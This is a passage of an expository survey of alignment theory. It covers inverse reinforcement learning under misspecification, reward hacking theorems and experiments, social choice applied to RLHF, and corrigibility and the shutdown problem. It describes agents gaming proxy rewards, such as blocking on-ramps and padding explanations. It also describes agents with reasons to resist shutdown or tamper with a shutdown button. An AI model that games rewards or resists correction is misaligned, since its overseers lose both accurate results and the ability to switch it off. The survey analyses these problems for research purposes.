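Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues measure error by comparing the numbers in two reward functions. A very small reward for cake and a very small penalty for it are close as numbers but lead to opposite actions, so Skalse and Abate instead compare how the reward functions rank policies. By that standard, neither Boltzmann rationality nor maximal causal entropy can guarantee a good answer if the observed behaviour deviates from the model even slightly. Getting the person's patience slightly wrong is just as dangerous. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that a nearly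 correct value would give a nearly correct result, but they have since proved that the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one.

These are worst-case claims, and some of the worst cases matter less than others. Someone who very slightly prefers cake and someone who very slightly prefers fruit behave almost identically, so a tiny error can make a machine confuse them, but the mistake does little harm to either. The result about patience is harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid it, provided that the true one is not among them. Neither team has shown how often large errors occur with real people, and Hong's experiments are encouraging but cover only simple tasks. If a machine then pursues the inferred reward, strong optimisation can make small errors in it matter more.

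### What language models change

Human writing contains many accounts of people who eat cake and regret it, but very few of people who hate cake and eat it because they always do what they hate. A model trained on that writing learns many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing.

When a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, people suspect that small classes were part of the reason. Nothing in a standard statistical model of preferences favours that explanation over Brown coming first alphabetically. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, condensed these into about ten themes, and restricted the statistical model to those themes. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the restriction improved predictions of choices that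 had not been used to fit the model. Letting participants correct the model's conclusions about them improved predictions further.

Language models can also help distinguish what people want from what their circumstances allow. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a simulated diner heads for a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes to a Chinese one instead. Two methods that relied only on a language model's reasoning raised the probability they assigned to the diner preferring Chinese food. A system that combined a language model with explicit calculations about planning correctly ranked Japanese food first.

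None of this contradicts Theorem 1, because the assumptions come from the training data, not the behaviour being explained. Better prediction doesn't show that the assumptions are right, since the degenerate pairs also predict perfectly. The same problem affects *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers gave language models personas with intended preferences and then tried to recover preferences from their choices. Estimating preferences and decision-making flaws together predicted new choices better than fixing the preferences at their intended values. The models' preferences may have differed from the intended ones, or the estimates may have absorbed errors in the assumptions about their flaws, and predictive accuracy alone cannot show which.

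*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that the borrowed assumptions are partly false. The researchers asked models to predict people's choices between thousands of pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, but only 0.48 with people's actual choices. When the task was instead to infer what someone wanted from what they chose, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers. People also assume that others are more rational than they really are, and the model had apparently learned the same mistake.

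Those models are now old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models make more human-like choices on tasks about preferences and more rational ones on tasks about beliefs, but the study tested the models' own choices, not their inferences about other people. If newer models still match human judgement, they can probably infer what Mara wants about as well as a sensible acquaintance could. That is far more than the claim that "machines cannot learn human preferences from behaviour" suggests, but an acquaintance who has only seen her eat cake may never guess that she wishes she didn't.

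## Must optimising an imperfect reward go wrong?

A reward function rarely matches exactly what people want, whether a machine learned it from behaviour or a designer wrote it by hand. It is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true one. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy, is a warning about such stand-ins. The usual wording is Marilyn Strathern's: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For instance, universities that wanted better ratings rejected their strongest applicants to look more selective.

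A theorem from 2022 shows that almost any imperfect proxy ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. This seems to turn Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb, into a mathematical result. The theorem is correct, but it covers only how policies are ranked, and people who worry about proxies are worried about outcomes.

### The theorem

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. In one of its examples, a robot earns one point of true reward for each room it cleans: attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it scores some policies equally when their true rewards differ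 but never reverses their order.

That holds only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it may also act at random. If it cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing, it averages 0.1 on both rewards. If it cleans the kitchen every day, it scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Theorem 1 shows that this happens almost everywhere, except when a reward function is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score, or when the two reward functions are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies alike. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on that set are equivalent. Roughly, an open set contains, along with each of its policies, every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. The set of all policies contains an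 open set, and so does the set of policies that score close to the maximum, so considering only high-scoring policies does not avoid the result.

The proof is short for policies that may toss a coin at the start and then stick with the outcome:

1. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable. Then some policy is the best under both, and some policy is the worst under both.
2. Mix these two, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's score rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum on both rewards.
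3. Take any other policy. It matches the mixture's score on the first reward at some value λ = α, and on the second at some value λ = β.
4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. That is a reversal, which step 1 excluded, so α = β.
5. Each policy therefore has a single number that fixes its place in both rankings, and the rankings are the same.

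Skalse and colleagues use a longer geometric argument for policies that choose afresh at every step.

### A reversal without harm

Suppose an agent has three actions, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | 1 |
| Always the second action | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Always the third action | 0 | 0 |
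| The first action 45% of the time, otherwise the third | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The true reward ranks the second policy above the last one, and the proxy ranks them in the opposite order, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Yet both rewards have the same best policy, which is always to take the first action, so an agent that fully optimises the proxy also earns the maximum true reward.

Stopping early does little damage either. The true reward of any policy equals its proxy reward plus 0.1 times the probability of the second action, so a change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward by at most 0.1. The possible loss is smaller for policies near the optimum. For example, a policy that takes the first action 99 per cent of the time and the second otherwise has a true reward of 0.995 and a proxy reward of 0.994. Switching to a policy that takes the first action 99.45 per cent of the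 time and the third otherwise raises the proxy reward to 0.9945 and lowers the true reward to the same figure, a loss of 0.0005.

Theorem 1 therefore proves that a reversal exists, but not that optimisation ends badly. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as a problem, even if the agent is unlikely to find that policy, as when an agent learning to wash dishes would have to stumble on a solution to climate change. Elsewhere they overstate their case, writing that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The second half follows only if "safely" means with a guarantee that improving the proxy never makes anything worse.

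### Finite sets of policies, and a correction

Theorem 2 of the same paper concerns finite sets of policies, such as the eight open to a robot that either always or never cleans each of three rooms. It shows that any true reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward function until it reverses the ranking of two policies. Before the reversal, two policies must tie, and the reward function at the first tie is the proxy.

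This was not quite true as first stated. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof used a condition the theorem left out. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, and A is better. A proxy that ranks A higher is equivalent to the true reward, one that ranks B higher is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial, so no proxy avoids all three. The same problem arises whenever the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, all lie on one line. The corrected theorem excludes this case. The correction is minor and does not affect Theorem 1, which the 2026 paper also derives by a different route.

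Theorem 2 is also weaker than it sounds. Skalse later explained in a forum post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, that the proxy the theorem guarantees can be a tiny alteration of the true reward function, so the result is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". To write such a proxy, a designer would already need to know almost everything about the true reward.

### Flawed models of the world

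An agent can have the right reward and still plan badly because it wrongly predicts what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Theorem 1 to this case. It calls a world model exploitable if some policy does better than another under the model but worse in reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every non-trivial world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does. A model can be exploitable in this sense and still be safe to use, as maps are.

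The paper reports that Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models, and presents this as bad news. But in its counterexample, every possible world model ranks the three available policies correctly. The counterexample has no interesting unexploitable model because even a very wrong model couldn't mislead the agent.

More useful is a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before reversals become large. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. A designer is willing to accept reversals of size up to ε. Then the safe horizon, roughly the number of future steps that can carry weight in the plan, is

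H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the model's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point and the designer accepts reversals of up to one point of reward, H is 11 steps. Cutting the error to a quarter of a percentage point raises H to 21. The limit is exact for the worst case, but some flawed models allow much longer plans.

### Doing worse than before

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking closer to what people fear. It compares a policy optimised for a proxy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before reward training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the three-action proxy above is harmless.

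Other proxies fail badly. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys when cars drive as people do. But an agent that controlled some of the cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway sped up while everyone else waited. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for this and three other tasks. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

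| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with a penalty for straying | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty works because the proxy was a good guide to begin with. Let r be its correlation with the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

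true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from the old ones. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the true gain is at least 0.25. With a proxy gain of 0.5 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

These results support pessimism about optimising a proxy without limit, and some optimism about optimising it within limits. They do not show how often proxies fail, since Laidlaw and colleagues chose tasks in which failure was likely. Skalse and colleagues mention an earlier study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The table also shows the penalty at its best strength, which a designer would have to estimate without seeing the true reward.

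### When staying close is not enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine the penalty developers normally use for chatbots. This penalty rises with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from their starting values. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and find that the outcome depends on how rare very large errors are. Errors are light-tailed if large ones become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed otherwise.

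If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying close to the original model and performing no better than it. They do this by very rarely giving a wildly overrated answer. An answer overrated by a million points adds ten to the average reward if it appears once in 100,000 replies, and with heavy tails, making it that common incurs almost no penalty for departing from the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

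If errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's quality, true reward instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Neither result settles the question for chatbots. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that appeared to have light tails, so the negative result probably does not apply to them. But the models' errors probably depend on the quality of the answer, so the positive result does not apply either. Suppose a scorer judges very good and very bad answers accurately but is erratic about ordinary ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary answers that it happens to overrate, and selecting for high scores does not produce better answers. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores exist. The team thinks that training with a fixed penalty on divergence would more likely produce a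 different policy, but expects trouble if developers cap the divergence instead.

### Catastrophe from one mistake

The most pessimistic theorems come from Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly drives true value to its minimum. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four outcomes. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. If the agent has the first three values right but rates the crash at 1, it will cause a crash.

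Cross and colleagues prove that this generalises. In a finite world where no outcome is perfect, a test that allows even one wrong value lets some catastrophic proxy through. In a continuous world, some catastrophic proxy passes however strict the test is, because the proxy's designer can hide a very narrow spike of value at the worst point. An agent that knows everything people care about can still be dangerous if it weighs those things differently. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction may serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate the food.

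These are worst-case claims, and Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The likelihood depends on where the errors occur. If someone picks one of the four railway outcomes at random and replaces its value with a random number between 0 and 1, the crash ends up with the highest value only 2.5 per cent of the time.

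More options make things worse, however. Suppose there are a million outcomes, the best is worth 0.9, and the reward gives 1 per cent of them random scores. The highest score almost certainly belongs to one of these 10,000 errors, so the agent gets an outcome no better, on average, than one picked at random. The case for pessimism is therefore strong if errors are scattered over a huge number of options and the agent can search all of them. A weaker search, or one that stays near familiar outcomes, is much less likely to find the errors.

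### What happens in experiments

Over-optimisation means that the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in language models in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then stalled or fell.

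Later work found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites findings that larger reward models lead to higher gold scores, and that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

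*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows how the turning point depends on the data. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and training may move the model by a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds no benefit and risks harm. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Because logarithms grow slowly, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the gain. This severely limits what imperfect feedback can achieve, but a developer who stops optimising in time keeps the gain.

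Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because the answers keep the same ranking. It also cites an analysis of methods that pick the best of several answers, in which the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

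In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. They trained a small language model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Since they knew the system's rules, a program could work out which facts had mattered to the decision. Training on the exact score raised the model's score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

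One proxy checked only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to justify the decision. The model learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight facts where three mattered. Its proxy score reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Other flawed proxies, which still ranked explanations almost correctly, did no harm. The padding proxy did damage in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the amount varied too much to predict, while the kind of failure was easier to foresee. Before training, the team measured how often each proxy scored the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tended to be too generous. They successfully used these measurements and a short trial run to predict which proxies would do harm.

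Developers can also repair a proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train an agent on a flawed proxy, compare its behaviour with that of a safer policy, and lower the reward wherever the comparison shows it was too high. On benchmarks that included the traffic and insulin tasks, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and a few corrections could restore good behaviour. The comparisons came from simulated judges who knew the true reward, whereas real judges may miss the fault. Repair also comes too late if the first failure does irreversible damage.

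## Can many values be combined into one target?

A developer who knew exactly what each person wanted would still have to decide whose preferences a chatbot should follow. Suppose three people rank three ways of answering a medical question.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Brief | Thorough | Cautious |
| Ben | Thorough | Cautious | Brief |
| Cal | Cautious | Brief | Thorough |

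Two of the three prefer brief to thorough, two prefer thorough to cautious, and two prefer cautious to brief. These majority preferences form a cycle, so majority voting gives no ranking.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have problems too. His theorem covers rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one collective ranking. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, lists its four conditions:

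- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two, and not on where anyone puts Z.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person always gets their way.

No rule meets all four conditions. The proof uses the voting cycle. A coalition is decisive if the collective ranking of any two options matches its members' ranking whenever they all agree.

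1. By Pareto efficiency, the coalition of everyone is decisive.
2. Pareto efficiency and independence together imply that a coalition that gets its way on one pair, against everyone else, is decisive on every pair.
3. Split a decisive coalition in two. Give one part Ann's ranking, the other part Ben's, and everyone outside the coalition Cal's. Both parts put thorough above cautious, so the collective ranking does too.
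4. If the collective ranking also puts thorough above brief, Ben's part has won on a pair where everyone else disagreed, so it is decisive. Otherwise brief is at least level with thorough and therefore above cautious, which only Ann's part wanted, so Ann's part is decisive.
5. Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive. Repeating the argument leaves one person, who is a dictator.

### Which condition to give up

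Rankings do not record how much people care. If people give scores instead, a rule that adds them up returns a complete ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator and compares X and Y using only the scores for X and Y. But the rule must count a point from Ann the same as a point from Ben, and people can exaggerate their scores. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem because they may not face these two problems. The point about comparing people's preferences is sound, but exaggeration is the subject of a different result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

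A chatbot may not need a complete collective ranking either. It can give Ann brief answers and Ben thorough ones, since the style of an answer mostly affects the person who reads it. Tailoring answers to each user does not work for requests that could harm someone else. A rule that ranks X above Y only when everyone agrees would meet Arrow's conditions other than completeness, but it would leave every pair unranked for Ann, Ben and Cal, who do not all agree about any of them.

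Limiting the preferences a rule must handle can also help. If the options lie on a scale from strict to permissive, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, majority voting produces no cycles.

That leaves independence, which many ordinary voting rules break. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three raters rank the answers X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y beats X by 7 points to 6. If the two raters then move Z to last place, X wins by 8 to 7, although no rater has changed their preference between X and Y. This may be reasonable, because placing Z between two answers may reflect a stronger preference between them. But the winner can then depend on which other answers are in the data.

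### What training on many people does

Developers have already given up independence, whether or not they meant to. In standard training from human feedback, a reward model fits scores r to people's choices by assuming that they prefer answer a to answer b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, cite a proof that if the scores can take any values, this method ranks answers by their Borda count. They then test the method against two axioms when the reward function must be linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The first axiom is Pareto efficiency. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and a linear reward function can produce it.

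The standard method fails both, as does any method that minimises a loss function of a broad, commonly used type. The counterexample uses two features, called "detail" and "warmth" here for clarity. Answers A, B and C have detail scores of 2, 1 and 0, and warmth scores of 1, 1 and 0. Each has a near-copy with slightly less detail, and C's copy also has slightly more warmth. Most voters rank A first and C last, and the rest do the opposite. Everyone prefers C's copy to C, the majority because they care a lot about warmth and the minority because they dislike detail. But the evenly spaced detail scores fit the majority's order of A, B and C so well that the standard method puts nearly all the weight on detail. It therefore scores C above its copy, even though every voter prefers the copy.

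This is a worst-case claim, and the Pareto failure depends on the linear reward function. With unrestricted scores, the Borda count respects unanimity. Real reward models are neural networks that can learn new features during training, so they are less likely to be limited to two features that cannot express what everyone wants. The majority failure is harder to avoid. In the Borda example above, three of the five raters submit the same ranking, X, Y, Z, and Y still wins. It is debatable whether that is a fault, since the other two raters put X last.

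Ge and colleagues also found a rule that satisfies both axioms. It gives each answer a Copeland score, which is the number of other answers it beats in a majority vote. Among the answers that a linear reward function can put first without contradicting any unanimous preference, the rule gives first place to the one with the highest score. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. A computer can do this efficiently. Where every ranking is possible, the rule meets Arrow's other three conditions, so his theorem implies that it must break independence. The rule also requires the majority's view of every pair of answers, whereas real raters each compare only a few. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing views from samples, but did not test whether the rule produces better chatbots.

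Samples can work well for yes-or-no questions. Qiu models training as a choice among available policies, based on randomly drawn pairs of a person and a question. To estimate how well every policy matches the whole population to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (c/ε²) V (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

answers, where c is a constant. V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of policies is. It is the largest number of questions for which the set includes every possible combination of answers. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so a billion people need no larger a sample than a million do. Given such a sample, picking the policy that agrees with the most answers comes within 2ε of the best available policy. The draw has to be random, however, and the people whom companies pay to rate answers are not a random sample of humanity.

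Arrow's problem returns when questions have three or more options. Qiu proves that, if every combination of rankings is available, no method based on samples can satisfy probabilistic versions of Pareto efficiency and independence and also settle, as the sample grows, on one order for every pair that does not split the population evenly. Non-dictatorship needs no separate condition, because the method treats people as interchangeable. Asking only yes-or-no questions does not fully avoid the problem. Three such questions are enough to reveal the cycle between Ann, Ben and Cal, and any consistent ranking must then overrule a majority on at least one question.

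### Conflicts within one person's values

Arrow's theorem is about people who disagree, but one person's values can conflict too. Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Eckersley uses several theorems from this field, including one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that starts from four plausible demands. The first is that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose a million people with a welfare of 100 are such a population, and a life with a welfare of 3 is barely worth living. The other three demands lead to a contradiction:

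1. Raise the million people to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. This is no worse, since the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living.
2. Put everyone at 2. If step 1 added enough people, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality and nearly everyone gains.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is clearly better.

The huge population at 3 is therefore better than the original million at 100, which contradicts the first demand.

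No complete ordering of outcomes can meet all four demands. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so it always produces a complete ordering. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not maximise a single utility function. Learning the function from human feedback would not help, because the result would still be a complete ordering.

Eckersley proposes two alternatives. In a partial ordering, the system can treat two outcomes as incomparable. It must leave at least two of the four comparisons open to escape a cycle like this one, because any three settle the fourth. In an uncertain ordering, the system gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ordering breaks at least one of the four demands, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25 per cent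 or more. For a cycle of n steps, at least one is 1/n or more.

The theorem is sound, but the advice needs further premises. A designer could keep a single utility function and give up one of the demands, as some philosophers do when they accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, happy one. Eckersley reasonably calls this irresponsible while there is so much uncertainty and so little political consensus, but that judgement is not part of the proof. The alternatives also have drawbacks. When a system cannot compare two outcomes, it might wait, ask a person or choose at random, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Waiting can itself do harm, as when patients go untreated while a hospital decides who should see a doctor first. Uncertainty does not help if the system averages over the possible utility functions and maximises the result,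 since the average is itself a utility function.

### Fair processes

If people have to give up some demand, they need a way to decide which one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true ones. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which proposes aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process.

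Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. This is true, and Arrow's theorem applies to any process that turns people's rankings into a complete collective ranking. But moving the problem can make it easier. People who disagree about taxes often accept the result of the same election, even though every voting rule breaks one of Arrow's conditions. A fair process can let people give reasons and change their minds, and it can settle a few urgent questions without ranking everything. Großmann's objection shows that somebody still has to make moral choices, but Gabriel and Keeling can accept that.

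### The cost of agreeing

Any process of this kind takes communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as N agents, some human and some AI, trying to agree on M objectives. They succeed if, for each objective, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

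M N² log(1/ε)

bits, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. From this he concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that developers should seek agreement on a short list of objectives.

The formula alone does not support such a strong conclusion. With 5 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, and ignoring an unknown constant, it gives a minimum of about 330,000 bits, or 42 kilobytes. The minimum grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so 100 objectives would need 20 times as much, still less than a megabyte. The number of bits becomes overwhelming if there is a separate objective for every possible state of the world, but whether human values are that numerous is a separate question.

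The number of agents matters more. For a billion agents and 5 objectives, the formula gives about 4 billion gigabytes. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, derives the N² by adding up the communication needed for every pair of agents. But one message can serve several pairs. If everyone sent an estimate to a coordinator and adopted the figure that came back, the number of messages would grow in proportion to N. The agents in the model cannot just adopt a figure, because each updates its own beliefs from its own starting point, but real institutions often work through a coordinator like this. They can also consult a random sample of people, as in Qiu's model.

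A stronger bound adds a term proportional to D, the number of possible states of the world in a task. Fifty yes-or-no facts already give more than a quadrillion states. This bound covers only methods in which the agents first construct a shared set of prior beliefs, and each bit of a message changes the odds by a limited factor. Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, with a number of messages of at most the order of

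M N² D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

The gap between N² and N⁷ leaves the true cost for large groups very uncertain.

A shorter list of objectives makes agreement easier, and Nayebi has separately studied corrigibility as a candidate for such a list. But an agent that maximises a short list may sacrifice whatever is not on it, which is how many imperfect proxies fail. A short list is safer as a set of limits on what an agent may do than as a full description of what it should pursue. Even when agents agree, they may all share the same mistaken estimate.

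### Two values that everyone shares

Even values that nobody disputes, such as helping people and doing no harm, can conflict. Mattsson and colleagues prove this for public advice to a defender and an attacker in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They do not think most real interactions are like this, but chose such games because help and harm can be defined precisely in them.

The second model drops the limits on computing power and gives the AI information that the players lack. Suppose two players each search one of two places for treasure and split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each can expect half. If the AI privately tells only the defender where the treasure is, she can expect three quarters. If it tells both players, each can again expect half.

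Partial advice can serve the defender better than complete advice. Suppose four situations are equally likely. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If the AI publicly identifies the situation every time, each side wins half the time on average. If it speaks only when the defender's choice matters, she wins all of those cases and half of the others, or three quarters overall. The attacker hears the same advice but gains nothing from it. Public advice can therefore sometimes help only the defender. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns advice that gives her a complete best strategy in every game.

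An AI that wants to help can also make things worse when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. In one of the paper's games, an attacker who does not know whether the defender is strong or weak makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that knows which she is will announce it when she is strong, because this deters the attack. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack, and the defender's average payoff falls to −3.5. She would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to staying silent whether she is strong or weak.

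## Can an agent be built that accepts correction and shutdown?

A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that being switched off would likewise prevent an agent from achieving almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell shortened the argument to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

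According to the argument, an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, but other reasons may outweigh it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, some of which may count against resisting. A coffee robot that also cares about its owner's wishes would have a reason not to hide from her to avoid shutdown. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove which agents will resist, and to design useful ones that will not.

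### Five requirements, and an early attempt to meet them

The standard requirements come from *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. They imagine an agent with a shutdown button and ask for a goal that would make it do five things:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
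3. It does not try to get the button pressed.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. It otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

They examined an idea of Armstrong's called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for whatever it loses by shutting down. Let N be the reward the agent expects from a plan if nobody presses the button. If someone does press it, the agent gets enough compensation to bring its expected reward up to N. When the probability of a press is p, the plan is worth

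pN + (1 − p)N = N.

Changing p gains the agent nothing, so it has no direct reason to block the button or to press it.

However, an agent that maximises N plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a robot expects to make 10 paperclips. If mending a loose wire in the button would take as long as making one paperclip, the robot leaves the wire loose. If the button contains enough metal for an eleventh paperclip, the robot melts it down. For the same reason, it doesn't care whether the robots it builds have buttons, so it fails the fourth requirement.

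It can also fail the third. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the robot makes 10 paperclips or none, so N is 5. Before the toss, the robot could rig the button to press itself if the result is none. The button then stays unpressed only if the result is 10, so N rises to 10. Soares and his co-authors called this "managing the news", and concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements.

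Koen Holtman later built on this approach. The agents in his *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) provably satisfy all five requirements and a sixth of his own. But the paper also describes a case in which an agent that meets all six is still less corrigible than people would want.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that have preferences between "lotteries", meaning sets of possible futures with a probability for each. The theorems use these conditions:

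| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do next and takes that into account | 1 |
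| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It cares about the effects of tampering, but not about tampering itself | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Better Chances | If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B | 1 |
| Completeness | It can rank any two lotteries, or else is exactly indifferent between them | 2, 3 |
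| Pareto Indifference | Only its success at each step and the time of shutdown matter to it | 3 |
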